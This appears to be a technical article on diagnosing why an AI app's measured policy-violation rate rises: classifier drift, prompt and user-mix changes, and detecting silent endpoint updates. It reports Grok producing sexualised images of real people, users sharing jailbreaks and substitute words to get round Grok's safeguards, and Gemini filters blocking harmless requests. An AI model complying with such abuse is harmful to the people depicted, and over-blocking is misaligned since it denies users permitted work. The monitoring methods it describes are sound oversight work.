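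Two mistakes can make a harmless line look like the cause of the violations. If the team picks requests because they were flagged, some will have been flagged by chance and will pass the next time, whatever the prompt. The team should therefore generate new answers under both prompts instead of comparing new answers with the original flags. If it tests 11 harmless lines separately at the 5% level, there is also a 43% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Retesting any suspect line on fresh requests guards against this.

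The test also has to recreate the conditions of the fault. If earlier posts in the thread set the tone, the final message alone would not have reproduced Grok's behaviour. xAI says it simulated whole threads to check its repair. Search results should also stay fixed, because live search could cause a violation unrelated to the line being tested. Willison quotes xAI's admission that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

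API customers can remove only the prompt lines they control. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API even when he supplied his own system prompt, which suggested that OpenAI was adding hidden instructions. Another user extracted what appeared to be the hidden text, including a default level of detail.

### Records that shorten the search

Version control stores every edit to a file with its date and author. A team that keeps its prompts this way can restore an earlier version exactly and see which lines changed. Willison has shown how useful this is by converting Anthropic's published prompts for its Claude chat apps into a history that readers can compare version by version.

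The record and the prompt hash described earlier should cover every instruction that other code adds, as well as the prompt file. At xAI, other code added the old instructions, so the published file could look normal while the model received 11 extra lines.

Rolling out a new prompt gradually lets a developer compare it with the old one, as with a new model. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less capable, and a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. Changing one thing at a time would also help. Anthropic released the length limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who switched to the model that day got new weights and new instructions together.

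Default settings are easy to overlook because users' settings files may not mention them. A useful log records the value sent with each request, whether the user chose it, and the version of the program. In Claude Code, users who had already chosen an effort level could have served as a comparison group after the default changed on 4 March. If only users on the default had begun to get worse answers, the change would have been the most likely cause.

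## When the classifier changes and the model does not

A classifier fault can account for the story-writing app's entire jump to 0.29%. A drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% is enough, because it doubles false alarms to about 400 a day.

The best-documented example of a changing classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Since 2017 it has scored short texts from 0 to 1 for *toxicity*, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Newspapers used it to moderate comments, and AI researchers used it to measure how often language models write abuse. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

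### Old text, new scores

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore text that other researchers had already scored with it. One collection, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its published scores dated from before September 2020, and the new ones from February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, though its counts give 46%. The text was the same both times, so the classifier must have changed.

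Many of the new scores look like improvements. The old version scored a sentence beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" at 0.84, and the new version scored it at 0.11. A sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, presumably because the club's name, Semen Padang, had raised the old score. Some inventive compound swear words that had scored low now scored high. An operator that tracked toxicity with Perspective could therefore have seen its toxicity rate fall by nearly half because the classifier had improved, even though the operator's own model had not changed.

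The update also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, kept the toxicity results each model received when it was added to the benchmark. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37 models. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

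When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored answers from several methods of making models less toxic, some methods' results moved more than others. One recent method, UDDIA, had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, measured as the average of the highest score among 25 answers to each prompt. Rescoring lowered this to 23.6%, but UDDIA now looked worse relative to the other methods, because the results it had been compared with came from older papers and fell too. Because scores can shift unevenly, an operator can't safely multiply last year's violation rates by a constant to make them comparable with this year's.

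According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. Nobody will be able to repeat this experiment after Perspective shuts down. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare later classifiers with it. An operator that still relies on Perspective has until the end of the month to score its stored answers with it.

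### Updates behind an unchanged name

Perspective's customers could not request an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but Pozzobon and colleagues report that it told users it could not announce every one and that scores might change without notice.

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint, which sorts text into 13 categories of harm, has a similar weakness. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the name omni-moderation-latest is an alias. OpenAI has warned customers in its moderation guide that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

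Recalibration matters because a moderation score is not usually a probability. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of such texts are toxic, and the same cut-off can flag a very different share of text after an update. RealToxicityPrompts included 25,000 sentences that originally scored 0.75 or higher, but after the rescoring only 5,228 sentences in the whole dataset did. A website that blocked everything from 0.75 upwards would have blocked 79% fewer of these sentences with the same settings.

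Operators who download a classifier avoid surprise updates to its weights. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma can be downloaded, but they read the content policy from a prompt, so whoever edits the prompt changes the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues complain that people version these prompts no more carefully than providers versioned their models. An operator can fix this by recording a hash of the classifier's prompt with every label.

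### Why correcting the rate does not settle the matter

Measuring the classifier's specificity on the day of the jump and putting it into the Rogan–Gladen formula from earlier may not give a reliable estimate of the true rate.

Suppose people read 5,000 acceptable conversations from that day and find that the classifier flagged five of them. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 0.10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. With an observed rate of 0.29% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate could be from 0.06% to 0.29%. This range includes both the usual 0.10% and the 0.21% that would mean violations had doubled.

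The formula is unstable here because it subtracts one small number from another of similar size. If violations were common and the dashboard showed 20%, the same uncertainty about false alarms would only change the estimate from 22.0% to 22.2%. For the story-writing app, measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly 400,000 labelled conversations, or all of its traffic for two days.

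### Reading what the classifier flagged and what it missed

Reading the flagged conversations is far cheaper, because a worse model and a worse classifier would produce a different mix of flags:

| | Usual day | Specificity has slipped | True violations have doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 380 | 580 | 580 |
| Real violations among them | 180 | 180 | 380 |
| Share that are real | 47% | 31% | 66% |

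In a random sample of 100 flags from the day of the jump, a reader would find about 31 real violations in one case and about 66 in the other. Sampling error rarely changes such a count by more than ten. Mixing in flags from an ordinary day and hiding the dates helps, since readers who expect a fault may unknowingly judge more strictly or leniently.

A lower share of real violations among flagged conversations shows that false alarms have increased, but it doesn't prove that anyone changed the classifier, because an unchanged classifier can also wrongly flag new kinds of conversation.

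Reviewing flagged conversations also can't uncover violations the classifier misses. If real violations double to 400 a day just as sensitivity halves to 45%, the classifier still catches 180 of them and raises about 200 false alarms. The dashboard still shows 0.19%, and 47% of the flags are still real. Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness, in which a system fails while its measurements look normal. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those a team could detect by adding a measurement. This failure is the second kind, because the team could detect it by reviewing a sample of unflagged conversations.

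A simple random sample is inefficient. Even on this bad day, 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain only about one of the 220 missed violations. Finding none would still be compatible with nearly 600 missed violations a day. The team can do better by dividing the unflagged conversations into groups, reading more from the riskiest ones, and scaling up each result:

estimated missed violations = Σ (conversations in the group × share of violations in its sample)

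If 2,000 conversations scored just below the threshold and readers find 40 violations in a sample of 500 of them, the full 2,000 contain about 160. The Pinterest system described earlier also uses machine learning to choose what to sample. The team still needs to sample some low-scoring conversations at random, because a classifier that has stopped recognising a type of violation may give it very low scores.

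Using one classifier for two jobs can make its misses almost impossible to detect. Hartmann and colleagues describe how AI developers used Perspective to filter training data and then to grade the resulting models, so its mistakes went unnoticed in both steps. An operator that uses the same classifier for its output filter and its dashboard has the same problem. Every answer that reaches a user has already passed the classifier, so the dashboard will show close to zero violations however many the classifier misses.

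### Scoring the same answers with both versions

The decisive test is to take stored answers from before and after the jump and score all of them with both the old and the new classifier. A team might get one of these results:

| Stored answers | Classifier changed: old version | Classifier changed: new version | Answers changed: old version | Answers changed: new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the jump | 0.19% | 0.29% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
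| Day of the jump | 0.19% | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.29% |

If the two classifier versions disagree about the same stored answers, the difference comes from the classifier. If one version gives different rates for the two days, the conversations have changed, though this test can't show whether the model or its users changed them. Both can happen at once, and the four rates then show roughly how much each contributed.

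The test is precise because both versions label every conversation, and the team can ignore those that get the same label from each. Suppose the new version flags 210 conversations that the old one passed, and passes 10 that the old one flagged. If each of these 220 differences were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √220, or about 15. The actual difference is 200. This is called McNemar's test. Reading the 220 conversations then shows which version is right and what kind of content they label differently. If most of the conversations contain nothing worse than a kiss, the fault is in the new version.

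The stored set must include unflagged conversations. If a team archives only what the old classifier flagged, a new version can only flag the same number or fewer, so any change will look like an improvement. The team should also save the exact text the classifier received. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If an app's answers grew longer, violations near the end could be left out of its violation rate even though the classifier and its threshold had stayed the same.

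If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the team can use that version's saved labels instead, which is how Pozzobon and colleagues detected Perspective's updates. But a language model used as a judge may label the same text differently the second time, so the team should run a *null test*, which here means scoring the stored answers twice with an unchanged classifier to see how many labels change by chance. If privacy rules prevent the team from keeping users' conversations, it can use invented ones. These can show that the classifier has changed, but they don't reliably show how much the change affects real traffic.

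### Changing a classifier on purpose

Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model. If the control scores change, the older models need rescoring too. An operator could rescore such a set every day and raise an alarm when the labels change by more than they did in the null test.

Before a planned switch, the team can run both versions of the classifier on the same live traffic for a week or two and plot both violation rates. The gap between them shows how much of the coming change on the dashboard will be due to the switch. The team should compare each category of violation separately, because an update can make a classifier stricter about violence and more lenient about sex while the total barely moves. They should also use human-labelled conversations to choose the new version's threshold, instead of copying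 the old one.

Rewriting the content policy raises a different problem, because it changes what counts as a violation. If the story-writing app bans graphic injuries from 1 December, stories that were acceptable in November now break the policy, and the true violation rate rises even if everyone writes the same stories. The human labels also go out of date, so readers have to relabel the control set under the new policy before anyone can measure the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Mixing old and new labels can mislead. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the models' answers and kept the old labels for the prompts, the models looked less toxic than when they rescored both.

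A new language can raise the rate even if the classifier and the policy stay the same. Studies collected by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Suppose the story-writing app still has 200,000 conversations a day, but a tenth of them are now in German, where the classifier's specificity is only 98.9%. That adds about 200 false alarms a day and raises the rate on the dashboard from 0.19% to 0.29%. The rate might fall instead if the classifier missed most abuse in the new language. The team therefore needs labelled samples in every language it serves.

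When the classifier is a language model, a dated or numbered model name is safer than an alias. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models' personas drift during long coding sessions, collected answers from seven models in July and September 2026 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge both batches. Its documentation gives the collection dates and warns that Mistral silently updates the models behind its "latest" aliases. Keeping the same judge matters because a judge's errors can cancel in a before-and-after comparison only if they are the same both times. Hartmann and colleagues also want researchers to disclose a judge's settings and system prompt, which others need to reproduce its labels.

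### The Gemini complaints of August 2026

In late August 2026, users complained that Google's Gemini app had started blocking harmless requests. The most detailed account is *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article on the anonymous blog The AI Downside. It traces the blocking to a version of the app released around 26 August, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users said the app blocked fiction that mentioned blood, and one said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating on Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

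The article is a useful lead but not a reliable source. It dates a supporting forum report to both 9 August and 9 September, the second of which is a day after the article's own date. It also treats complaints about AI Studio, Google's website for developers, as part of the same tightening. But a user in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, dates the AI Studio change to around 11 March, more than five months before the app update.

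Complaints about the app also predate the August version. By June, an App Store reviewer had objected that Gemini cut off normal conversations as unsafe. Workalizer's *Gemini's Overzealous Safety Filter*, a company blog post online before 26 August, quotes a developer who said Gemini had begun to flag its own code. The falling rating is also weak evidence because MWM, the app-tracking company that reported it, had linked an earlier fall in June to complaints about hallucinations.

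Some of the new refusals could also have come from a new model instead of a filter, if the app had begun to use Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) confirms that the company launched the model that month, but the claim that Google tightened the app's filters rests on users' reports.

The AI Studio posts are better evidence that a separate filter was blocking text. Users watched the site erase text that the model had already written, and one reported in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* that the Gemini app translated texts that AI Studio blocked. Another said that AI Studio blocked a request in Persian but accepted the same request in English. That would fit the uneven treatment of languages found in Perspective, but the model also writes a different answer in each language, so the filter was not checking the same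 text. Reports that a blocked request usually succeeded on the second or third try have the same problem, because the model can write a different answer each time. Google could check whether the filter changed by running the same stored answers through the versions from before and after 11 March. Users in the thread complained that the company had not told them whether the blocking was intentional.

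Even if Google did tighten its filters, a surge in blocks would not mean more violations, for the reasons given earlier. Here is what a much stricter output filter might do to the story-writing app in one day:

| | Old filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Violating answers the model writes | 400 | 400 |
| Violating answers blocked | 200 | 280 |
| Acceptable answers blocked | 50 | 2,000 |
| Total blocks | 250 | 2,280 |
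| Violating answers that reach users | 200 | 120 |

The number of blocked answers increases ninefold, but the model writes as many violating answers as before, and fewer of them reach users. Reading 100 blocked answers from each day would reveal the stricter filter, because the number of acceptable answers in the sample would rise from about 20 to about 88.

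## When users change: telling traffic from model behaviour

If both versions of the classifier show more violations in the story-writing app's conversations than before, the team still has to find out whether the model or the users changed, because a change in users can explain the entire increase.

Suppose in role-play, where the user and the model speak as characters in a story, 4% of conversations break the policy. In ordinary chats, such as requests for comments on a draft, 0.02% do. Role-play normally makes up 2% of conversations. Then a popular video recommends the app for role-play, and its share grows to 4.8% while total traffic stays the same.

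| | Usual day | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play conversations | 4,000 | 9,600 |
| Violations in role-play (4%) | 160 | 384 |
| Ordinary conversations | 196,000 | 190,400 |
| Violations in ordinary chats (0.02%) | 39 | 38 |
| True violation rate | 0.10% | 0.21% |

The true violation rate has doubled, but the model is no more likely than before to break the policy in either segment, so rolling it back would not help.

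### Dividing a rise between mix and rates

The mix of conversations and the rates within them can also change together. Demographers have long had the same problem, because a country's death rate can rise when its population ages, even if people of every age are healthier. In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a difference into two parts. For violations, it works like this:

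change in the total rate = Σ (new share − old share) × average rate + Σ (new rate − old rate) × average share

The sums run over the segments, and each average is halfway between a segment's old and new values. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of the rates.

If role-play grows from 2% to 3.5% of conversations while its violation rate rises from 4% to 5.5%, the overall violation rate again goes from 0.10% to 0.21%.

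| Segment | Effect of the mix | Effect of the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1.5 points × 4.75% = 0.0713 points | 1.5 points × 2.75% = 0.0413 points |
| Ordinary chats | −1.5 points × 0.02% = −0.0003 points | 0 |
| Total | 0.0710 points (63%) | 0.0413 points (37%) |

These percentages depend partly on a convention. The change in mix alone would account for 53% of the rise, and the higher rate alone for 27%. The other 20% arises only because the additional role-play conversations also had the higher rate. Kitagawa's method splits that 20% equally between the two causes, so it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 63% and 55%.

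The choice of segments can matter much more. If half of role-play is romance, with a violation rate of 7%, and half is adventure, with a rate of 1%, the average is 4%. If romance then grows to three-quarters of role-play, the average rises to 5.5%, although neither rate has changed. A team that separated romance from adventure would attribute the whole rise to the change in mix. Finer segments are worth trying before a team blames the model, provided each still contains more than a handful of violations.

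The team should assign each conversation to a segment based only on the user's first message. If it uses the whole conversation, a model that starts role-playing without being asked will enlarge the role-play segment, and the model's misbehaviour will look like a change in users.

### The Grok image surge

Around New Year 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that a new image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest surged that day.

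According to data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

The Times, a European nonprofit and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The European nonprofit's results appear in Bouchaud's report *Grok Unleashed* (2026).

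| Estimate | Images examined | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | One AI model found women and another judged sexual content; people checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | An AI tool identified sexualised images | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
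| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December–1 January | A Gemini model described each image; a manual check covered 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table behind the CCDH's total. The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled the result up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made, which gave about 3 million, or 65%. The random sample was so large that sampling error would change the 65% by less than a point. The gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from the CCDH's broader definition, which included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear. Bouchaud's results support the lower figure, because women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, or about 43% of all images.

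Daily counts are also fairly consistent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 images an hour over 24 hours, or roughly 160,000 a day. Peryton Intelligence, a company quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026), counted 199,612 requests on 2 January, the peak day. The Times's figure of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days averages 200,000 a day.

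The number of sexualised images certainly rose. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the later 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many. It is much harder to say how much of the rise came from the editing feature and how much from the trend.

The timing offers a little evidence. If Holyrood's date is right, users had the feature for the last two of the nine days before Musk's posts. Even if Grok made all 311,762 images in those two days, that would be about 156,000 a day, a third of the later average. So the feature's arrival did not immediately produce the later volume, and publicity probably mattered a great deal. But Musk's post also advertised what Grok could do, and the trend could hardly have grown so large if Grok had refused the requests. The trend also began before the feature launched. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up from Bouchaud's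 organisation, reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout December.

To separate the causes properly, an investigator would need two numbers from before and after 29 December:

violation rate = share of requests that seek a forbidden image × share of those requests that Grok fulfils

A trend raises the number of requests for violating images, while a more capable or more permissive system raises the share of requests that produce them. None of the three estimates gives both figures, because all three started from images that Grok had posted and therefore left out its refusals. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH did not look at prompts, so it could not separate edited photographs from pictures Grok made from text alone. Bouchaud's sample covers four days on each side of the launch, but the report gives one figure for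 all eight days.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, came closer to separating the two numbers. They collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed about 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image. They used a model to check first whether the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person, and then, by comparing the original and final images, whether Grok had complied. It found both in 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%. After human annotation, the estimate fell to about 3%. The model could not retrieve the images for another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would be 5.7%.

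This design would have been valuable in December, although it too omits requests that Grok refused without making an image. The 3% can't be compared with the earlier 53%, because only one figure includes images of consenting adults in bikinis.

### Whether new users explain the fall in January

X responded to the surge by changing both who could generate images with Grok and the safeguards on those images. It limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or 9 January, according to AI Forensics. On 14 January it announced that Grok would stop editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, and took this as a sign of new safeguards.

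But verified users had meanwhile gone from generating 22% of images to generating nearly all of them. That change alone could explain the fall only if fewer than 10% of verified users' images had shown minimal attire in December. For the overall share to be 53%, at least 65% of unverified users' images would then have had to show it. Such a large gap between the groups is unlikely, and AI Forensics could test for it by splitting its December images by account type.

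Safeguards are therefore a good explanation, but users may also have become more cautious after Musk warned on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Conger and colleagues report that Grok continued to put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits after the new block, so the size of the improvement depends on whether the classifier counts those images.

### OpenAI's child-safety reports

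OpenAI sends reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. The figures for the first half of 2024 come from a letter that an OpenAI policy executive wrote to two US senators (Park, 2024). OpenAI published the 2025 figures in a short report, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives the 2026 figures.

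| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold. If the average report had still included 3.4 pieces, the 2025 content would have filled about 21,700 reports instead of 75,027. Much of the increase in reports therefore reflects a drop in the amount of content per report, which OpenAI doesn't explain. The content count is also flawed, since it can include the same image several times if the image appears in different accounts.

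Neither count measures what the model produced. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company reports uploads and requests. For example, some users upload illegal images and ask ChatGPT to describe them. OpenAI reports these users even when its systems detect the image and stop the model from answering, so it would still file reports if the model refused every request.

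More users would produce more reports even if each user behaved as before. But if the number of users had quadrupled, the content per user would still have risen nearly sixfold. More places to upload images could account for some of that rise. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to more users on 9 December 2024, between the two periods, though Park wrote that only a small group could upload images or videos of people at first. OpenAI's reports don't include the number of uploads, so outsiders can't calculate how much this contributed.

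Detection also changed. In April 2024, midway through the first period, OpenAI announced a partnership with Thorn, which makes tools for finding abusive images. OpenAI's European transparency report for 2024 says the company used Thorn's classifiers to scan every image and video uploaded to its consumer services, and compared the uploads with a database of known material. Human moderators reviewed what the classifiers found. A company that scans more uploads or hires more reviewers will report more abuse even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

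A better classifier can reduce the number of raw flags. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones.

Changes in the law can also raise report counts. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* says reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 to 62,891 between the same two half-years, and attributes the rise to a law that made such reports mandatory. National totals can also depend on a single company. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and none of Amazon's reports contained information investigators could act on.

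OpenAI's 79-fold rise therefore doesn't show whether its models became more willing to produce abusive material. OpenAI could learn more from the number of confirmed cases per million scanned uploads, which would adjust for the growth in uploads as long as the scanner and review process stayed the same. It could also track the share of prohibited requests that the model fulfilled, which would measure the model's own behaviour.

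### When the decomposition blames the wrong cause

Kitagawa's method shows which segments the additional violations came from and whether those segments grew or got worse. It can't show why.

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak that works in role-play, and enough people copy it to raise the role-play segment's violation rate from 4% to 5.5%. The method attributes the rise to a change in the segment's rate, so the team may conclude that the provider changed the weights, even though the model would have answered the same prompts the same way last month.

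Users do share techniques for prompting models. The Guardian describes roughly 500 posts to Grok, sampled by a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, in which users coached one another on prompts. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by Lefkowitz that identified substitute words people used to get around Grok's safeguards. Still, AI Forensics found that simple requests worked during the surge, so most users probably didn't need these techniques.

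The opposite error is just as easy to make. If new weights make the model more permissive, some users will notice and tell others, and role-play will grow. The method attributes that growth to the traffic mix, even though the new weights caused it.

### Giving old and new models the same requests

The first remedy is to rerun stored prompts. The team sends the current model a fixed set of requests collected before the jump and compares the violation rate with the earlier rate for the same set. New users can't affect the result because their requests are not in the set.

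For the same reason, the stored set won't contain the new jailbreak. If new weights made the model vulnerable to it, the old prompts could give the same results as before and the team would wrongly clear the model. It therefore also needs to send today's live requests to an old snapshot, without showing the answers to users. Here is what the two tests might find if the weights had stayed the same and a jailbreak had spread, or if new weights had made the model more permissive:

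| Requests | Jailbreak: old snapshot | Jailbreak: current model | Permissive: old snapshot | Permissive: current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From before the jump | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| From the day of the jump | 0.21% | 0.21% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

In the jailbreak case, the old snapshot violates policy as often as the current model on today's requests, so new weights did not cause the rise. In the case of the more permissive model, which uses the figures from the mixed example, the old snapshot would have had a violation rate of 0.16% on today's requests. The new weights account for the remaining 0.05 percentage points.

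The other 0.06 points come from the growth in role-play, but the permissive model may have contributed to that growth. To find out, the team can randomly assign users to the old snapshot or the current model for a few weeks. If role-play grows mainly among people with the current model, the model is contributing to the growth. The assignment has to be by user, because people who are reassigned for every conversation can't form a habit with either model. Even then, people in both groups may hear that the app has become more permissive, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it is.

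In the mixed example, the team could keep the tests small by rerunning only the 7,000 role-play conversations from the day of the jump. It should generate new answers with both models and keep everything else the same. The old snapshot would break the policy in about 280 conversations and the current model in about 385. If the conversations are independent, the difference is about four standard deviations.

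Long conversations are harder to compare. A user's third message responds to the model's second answer, so replaying a whole conversation from the current model gives the old snapshot a history it might never have written. If the current model has already begun an explicit scene, the old snapshot may continue it. Comparing only the answers to first messages avoids this but misses violations that build up gradually. A useful compromise is to compare both models' next answers at several points in the conversation and report the results for first messages separately.

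Some teams can't run the test. A lab can keep its old weights, but an API customer loses access to a snapshot when the provider retires it. The law can also prevent testing. OpenAI notes that testing models with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material, is illegal in the United States, so it could not use the test to investigate its child-safety reports.

### Counting accounts as well as conversations

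When the old snapshot gives the same rate as the current model, the team still needs to know whether the new requests come from a wide public or from a few people. These invented results show how the 220 additional violations a day might be distributed:

| | Coordinated accounts | Spreading jailbreak | More permissive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts behind the additional violations | 11 | 190 | 200 |
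| Accounts created that week | 11 | 20 | 15 |
| Violations that followed requests with the same distinctive wording | 215 | 170 | 5 |

Coordinated accounts often appear together and send nearly identical requests. A jailbreak spreads among established users, whose requests suddenly become similar. After a model becomes more permissive, people who ask for the same things as last week begin to get different answers when the new version reaches them.

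One simple check is to count each account at most once a day. The 11 coordinated accounts then add 11 violations instead of 220, while the other two causes still add about 200. But a group could send one request from each of 220 accounts. The team would then have to look for shared payment details, network addresses or creation times. It might also find one person behind several accounts, since OpenAI says some people it bans return by opening new accounts.

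Normal use gives these counts a baseline. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot on X, found that most users prompted it only once and that the most active 1% accounted for 8.56% of activity. If 1% of accounts suddenly produced half of all violations, that would suggest a script or an organised group. In Bouchaud's sample from the surge, 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images, a little over two each. The sample was incomplete, so the real number per user was higher, but a handful of very busy accounts could not have produced that result.

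## Detecting a changed endpoint from outside: 189 endpoints watched hourly

An API customer that has ruled out its own users, system prompt and classifier as the cause still has to find out whether the provider changed something. The model version returned by the API may not reveal a change, and OpenAI's more detailed system_fingerprint field changes too often to be a useful alarm. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names over two months and received between 37 and 223 different fingerprints for each name, even for dated snapshots.

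The alternative is to test the model's output. The cheapest method, which Chauvin and colleagues call log-probability tracking, needs one letter of input and one token of output.

### One letter in, one token out

The test sends the letter "x" many times, each time requesting a single token and the log probabilities of the most likely candidates (usually 5 to 20). Batch effects make these log probabilities vary slightly, so the test compares their averages from two periods.

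Here is an invented example with two candidate tokens and three calls a day:

| Call | "It", Monday | "X", Monday | "It", Tuesday | "X", Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.62 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.22 | −0.61 | −0.98 |
| Average | −0.51 | −1.20 | −0.61 | −1.00 |

The average for "It" moved by 0.10 and the average for "X" by 0.20. The test statistic *S* is the mean of these absolute differences:

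*S* = (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.15

To see whether noise could produce a difference of 0.15, the test pools the six calls, splits them at random into two groups of three and recalculates *S*. If nothing changed on Tuesday, the day labels are arbitrary, and random splits should often give a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of splits that do. Only 2 of the 20 possible splits reach 0.15, the real one and the same split with the days swapped, so the p-value is 10%. With three calls a day it can never be lower, however large the change, but with ten it can be as low as 1 in 92,000.

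When a candidate is missing from one call's list, the test gives it the lowest log probability on that list, since its real value can't be higher.

Detecting a change takes far fewer calls with log probabilities than with the chosen tokens alone. In the example, the probability of "It" fell from 60% to 54%. An outsider who saw only the chosen token would need more than 1,000 answers from each day to detect that drop, according to the earlier formula for comparing two prompts.

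Fine-tuning or quantizing a model usually alters nearly all its weights, which slightly shifts its output even on unrelated prompts. A prompt as short as the letter "x" can therefore reveal a change that also affects the model's other answers. When Chauvin and colleagues tried longer prompts of up to 33 tokens, detection improved by only about one percentage point.

### Testing the method on known changes

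To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in total. They fine-tuned some versions on 1 to 512 real chatbot conversations. In others, they deleted weights or added random noise to them. They compared each version with its original 1,000 times and also ran 1,000 null tests on each original.

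They scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that a test of an altered model gives a larger difference than a null test. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
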